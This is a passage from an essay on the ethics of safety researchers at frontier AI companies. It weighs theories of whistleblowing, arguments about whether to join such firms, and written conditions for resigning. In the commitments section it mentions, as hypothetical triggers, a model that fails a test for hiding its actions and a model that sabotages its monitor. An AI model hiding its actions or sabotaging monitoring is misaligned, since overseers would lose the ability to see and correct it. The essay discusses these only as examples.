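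Davis thought the point of whistleblowing was to avoid taking part in a wrong. According to CIO Wiki, he held that an employee must blow the whistle if she believes her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains that De George's duty to blow the whistle depends on preventing harm, whereas on Davis's view complicity is wrong whatever the consequences.

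This means Nadia no longer has to show that her disclosure would work. She also doesn't have to show that the catastrophe will happen, because taking the risk could itself be wrong, just as drunk driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. But she still has to show that a lawful project is seriously wrong, and her company would answer that if it stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead.

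Davis's theory has more trouble with safety work that makes a product easier to release. Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the company releases it as it is. Nadia's team builds a filter that reduces the chance to 2 per cent, and the company then releases the model. Whether the filter made the world safer depends on what the company would have done without it.

| Chance of release without the filter | Risk without the filter | Risk with the filter |
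|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 2% |
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% |

If the company would probably have released the model anyway, Nadia's team has halved the risk. If it would probably have held the model back without a working filter, her team has doubled the risk by building one. Her work contributed to the release in both cases, so a theory based on contribution alone would treat them alike, although she should be proud of one and worried about the other. Davis could reply that the filter in the first row doesn't contribute to the wrong, because it makes the release less reckless. But that reply relies on consequences, which his theory was meant to avoid.

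Some philosophers would say that a researcher who objects to a release in a meeting and then writes the safety case for it is still complicit in the decision. Similarly, if a man tells his friend that robbing a bank is wrong and then drives him there, we consider him complicit, because by driving he treats the robbery as acceptable. Staff who contribute nothing to a release may be complicit too. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) treats silence as one way to be complicit when many people know about wrongdoing at a company and say nothing.

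Davis also counts only current insiders as whistleblowers. On his account, Nadia could escape the duty by resigning without explanation, even though the company would keep using her filter. This seems wrong for AI companies, where many of the best-known warnings have come from people who had just left. A former employee who knows about a serious danger plausibly still has a duty to warn people, even if Davis wouldn't call it whistleblowing.

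Jing also describes a theory by Ceva and Bocchiola that treats whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself. For some employees, such as internal investigators, reporting a problem is part of the job. The theory describes a safety researcher's ordinary work better than De George or Davis does, and it makes reporting less of a heroic act. But Jing objects that it relies on the organisation already being transparent and working well. The theory gives Nadia little guidance once her company has heard and rejected her objection.

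### Whether to take the job at all

A researcher who never joins a frontier AI company avoids most of these problems, but people who give career advice in the safety community disagree about whether she should join. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, answers "it's complicated". An earlier version said that "many roles" at these companies had a high potential to reduce risks from AI. The last substantial update, in August 2024, changed this to "some roles", after a year in which the organisation became more worried about the companies. Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers not to work at any of them, argued in 2025 that the answer is always no.

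Access is the strongest reason to join a frontier AI company. 80,000 Hours points out that staff may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would outside. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important safety research, but thinks it is too little and too late. He adds that a company will also use the results to make its models more capable, and may forbid researchers from taking their knowledge elsewhere. 80,000 Hours accepts that some alignment research speeds up AI development, but guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall. Outside assessors now have some inside access too, which slightly weakens the case for joining. However, their agreements with OpenAI cover weeks or months, while an employee can work on a problem for years.

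People who hope to influence a company from within have a weaker case. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. That is evidence that one company can influence others, but it doesn't show that a new employee can influence her own. Rogero argues that the most reckless company sets the pace, and that safety-minded staff have a limited amount of credibility, which they can use up. 80,000 Hours largely agrees, and says influencing a company's culture should be a bonus, not the main reason to join.

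Employees can also warn the world, at least in theory. Rogero supports the idea of having someone in place to do this, but he sees three problems:

- Companies may show their most important information only to senior staff.
- A company may move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so she has only one chance.
- No single event may be alarming enough to persuade outsiders, so she may wait too long for better evidence.

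His first two points apply more to secrets than to opinions. Evan Hubinger has given frightening estimates for years and still leads a team at Anthropic. Junior staff also learn important things, as the Merck statistician did by counting the deaths in the Vioxx trials. The third point is harder to answer and presents the same difficulty Nadia had with De George's fourth condition.

Safety staff may also make a company look more responsible than it is. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that visible safety work helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell products. He also argues that managers can reassign safety researchers to work they never agreed to do. He thinks the decision is partly collective, because if the whole community stopped recommending these jobs, the public would see that it did not condone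 the AI race. A spokesman for 80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these companies, sometimes even outside safety, can be the best career step for some people.

One commenter gave Ellen a better answer, arguing that the company will do much the same work whoever takes the job, but people in an organisation gradually come to share beliefs, and a thousand employees who fear a catastrophe might make different decisions from a thousand who don't. This argument depends on newcomers influencing their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them. Ellen and Rogero expect the opposite, and the experiments on biased judgement somewhat support their worry. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to consider whether they are unusually resistant to social pressure and incentives, but people are bad at judging this about themselves.

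The commenter also relied on replaceability, the idea that somebody else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this convincing, because a person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate and so will do more harm if the work is harmful. It also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself, even when somebody else would do it. And a researcher who says that her contribution to a dangerous model makes no difference because she is replaceable has to explain why her contribution to its safety would make a large one.

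Rogero's "always" is too strong. He makes a good case against joining a company to build more capable models while hoping to steer it or raise the alarm one day. His case is much weaker against jobs that need inside access and reduce risk even if the company is irresponsible, such as protecting models from thieves. Most safety research falls between these. An applicant to a safety team could ask what the company would have done without the team's work over the previous year. If it would have released the same models on the same dates with worse safeguards, the team is probably doing some good.

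### Commitments made in advance

A researcher who decides to join a frontier AI company can try to protect her later judgement by setting limits before she starts. 80,000 Hours advises staff to be ready to quit, keep some savings, and stay in close contact with people outside the company who care about the same risks.

A safety researcher could write down conditions for resigning. Thiokol's engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings one flight at a time, and a researcher could accept worse test results in the same way. A useful condition describes an event she would recognise, such as "I will resign if the company releases a model that has failed the company's test for hiding its actions, unless an outside evaluator agrees to the release." A promise to leave "if the company becomes reckless" is almost useless, because her idea of recklessness may change along with the company.

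A researcher could refuse equity. She would then not risk losing millions of dollars by leaving or by frightening investors, and an evaluator or government institute that might hire her later would be reassured. But she could lose most of her pay, and with it the chance to build large savings that may make it easier to resign. She could get some of the same benefits by asking for more cash in place of equity, or by selling her shares as soon as the rules allow.

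**She could tell an outsider what her limits are.** She may think harder before accepting a risk she called unacceptable last year if she knows she will have to explain the change to a friend, which would be embarrassing. The friend could also notice a change that she has missed. Confidentiality makes this harder, because if she says in January that she will resign when a model sabotages its monitor, and then resigns in June, her friend can guess what happened. She could avoid this by giving the friend several conditions and not saying which the company had met.

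These are good reasons, but there is very little evidence that such commitments work. Rogero reports that some AI company staff say privately they would blow the whistle if they saw an imminent danger, but nobody knows how many would. In the Amsterdam study, far more students predicted they would report an unethical experiment than reported one. A written condition is also a prediction about one's own behavior, though a prediction made for a particular event may be more reliable than a guess in a questionnaire.

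The evidence for refusing equity is mixed too. Moore and colleagues' agents favoured their own side even when paid a fixed fee, so refusing shares may not make a researcher impartial. But they had only a few dollars at stake, and refusing millions could still reduce a researcher's bias. Jacob Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so unvested equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving, but one case can't show whether having no equity makes people more likely to leave.

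A condition for resigning that made sense in 2024 may be a bad reason to leave in 2026, and a researcher who resigns because of it could abandon useful work at the worst time. But the condition won't restrain her if she can rewrite it whenever she likes. A reasonable compromise would be to let changes take effect only after 30 days and a conversation with the outsider.

An outside body could test whether written conditions make a difference. It could recruit new safety staff from several companies, ask a random half to deposit sealed conditions with it, and ask everyone each year whether they had objected to anything or thought about leaving. Participants who had deposited conditions could open their own envelopes when they left or after three years in the job, and say whether the company had met any of the conditions and what they had done about it. They would not have to say which ones.
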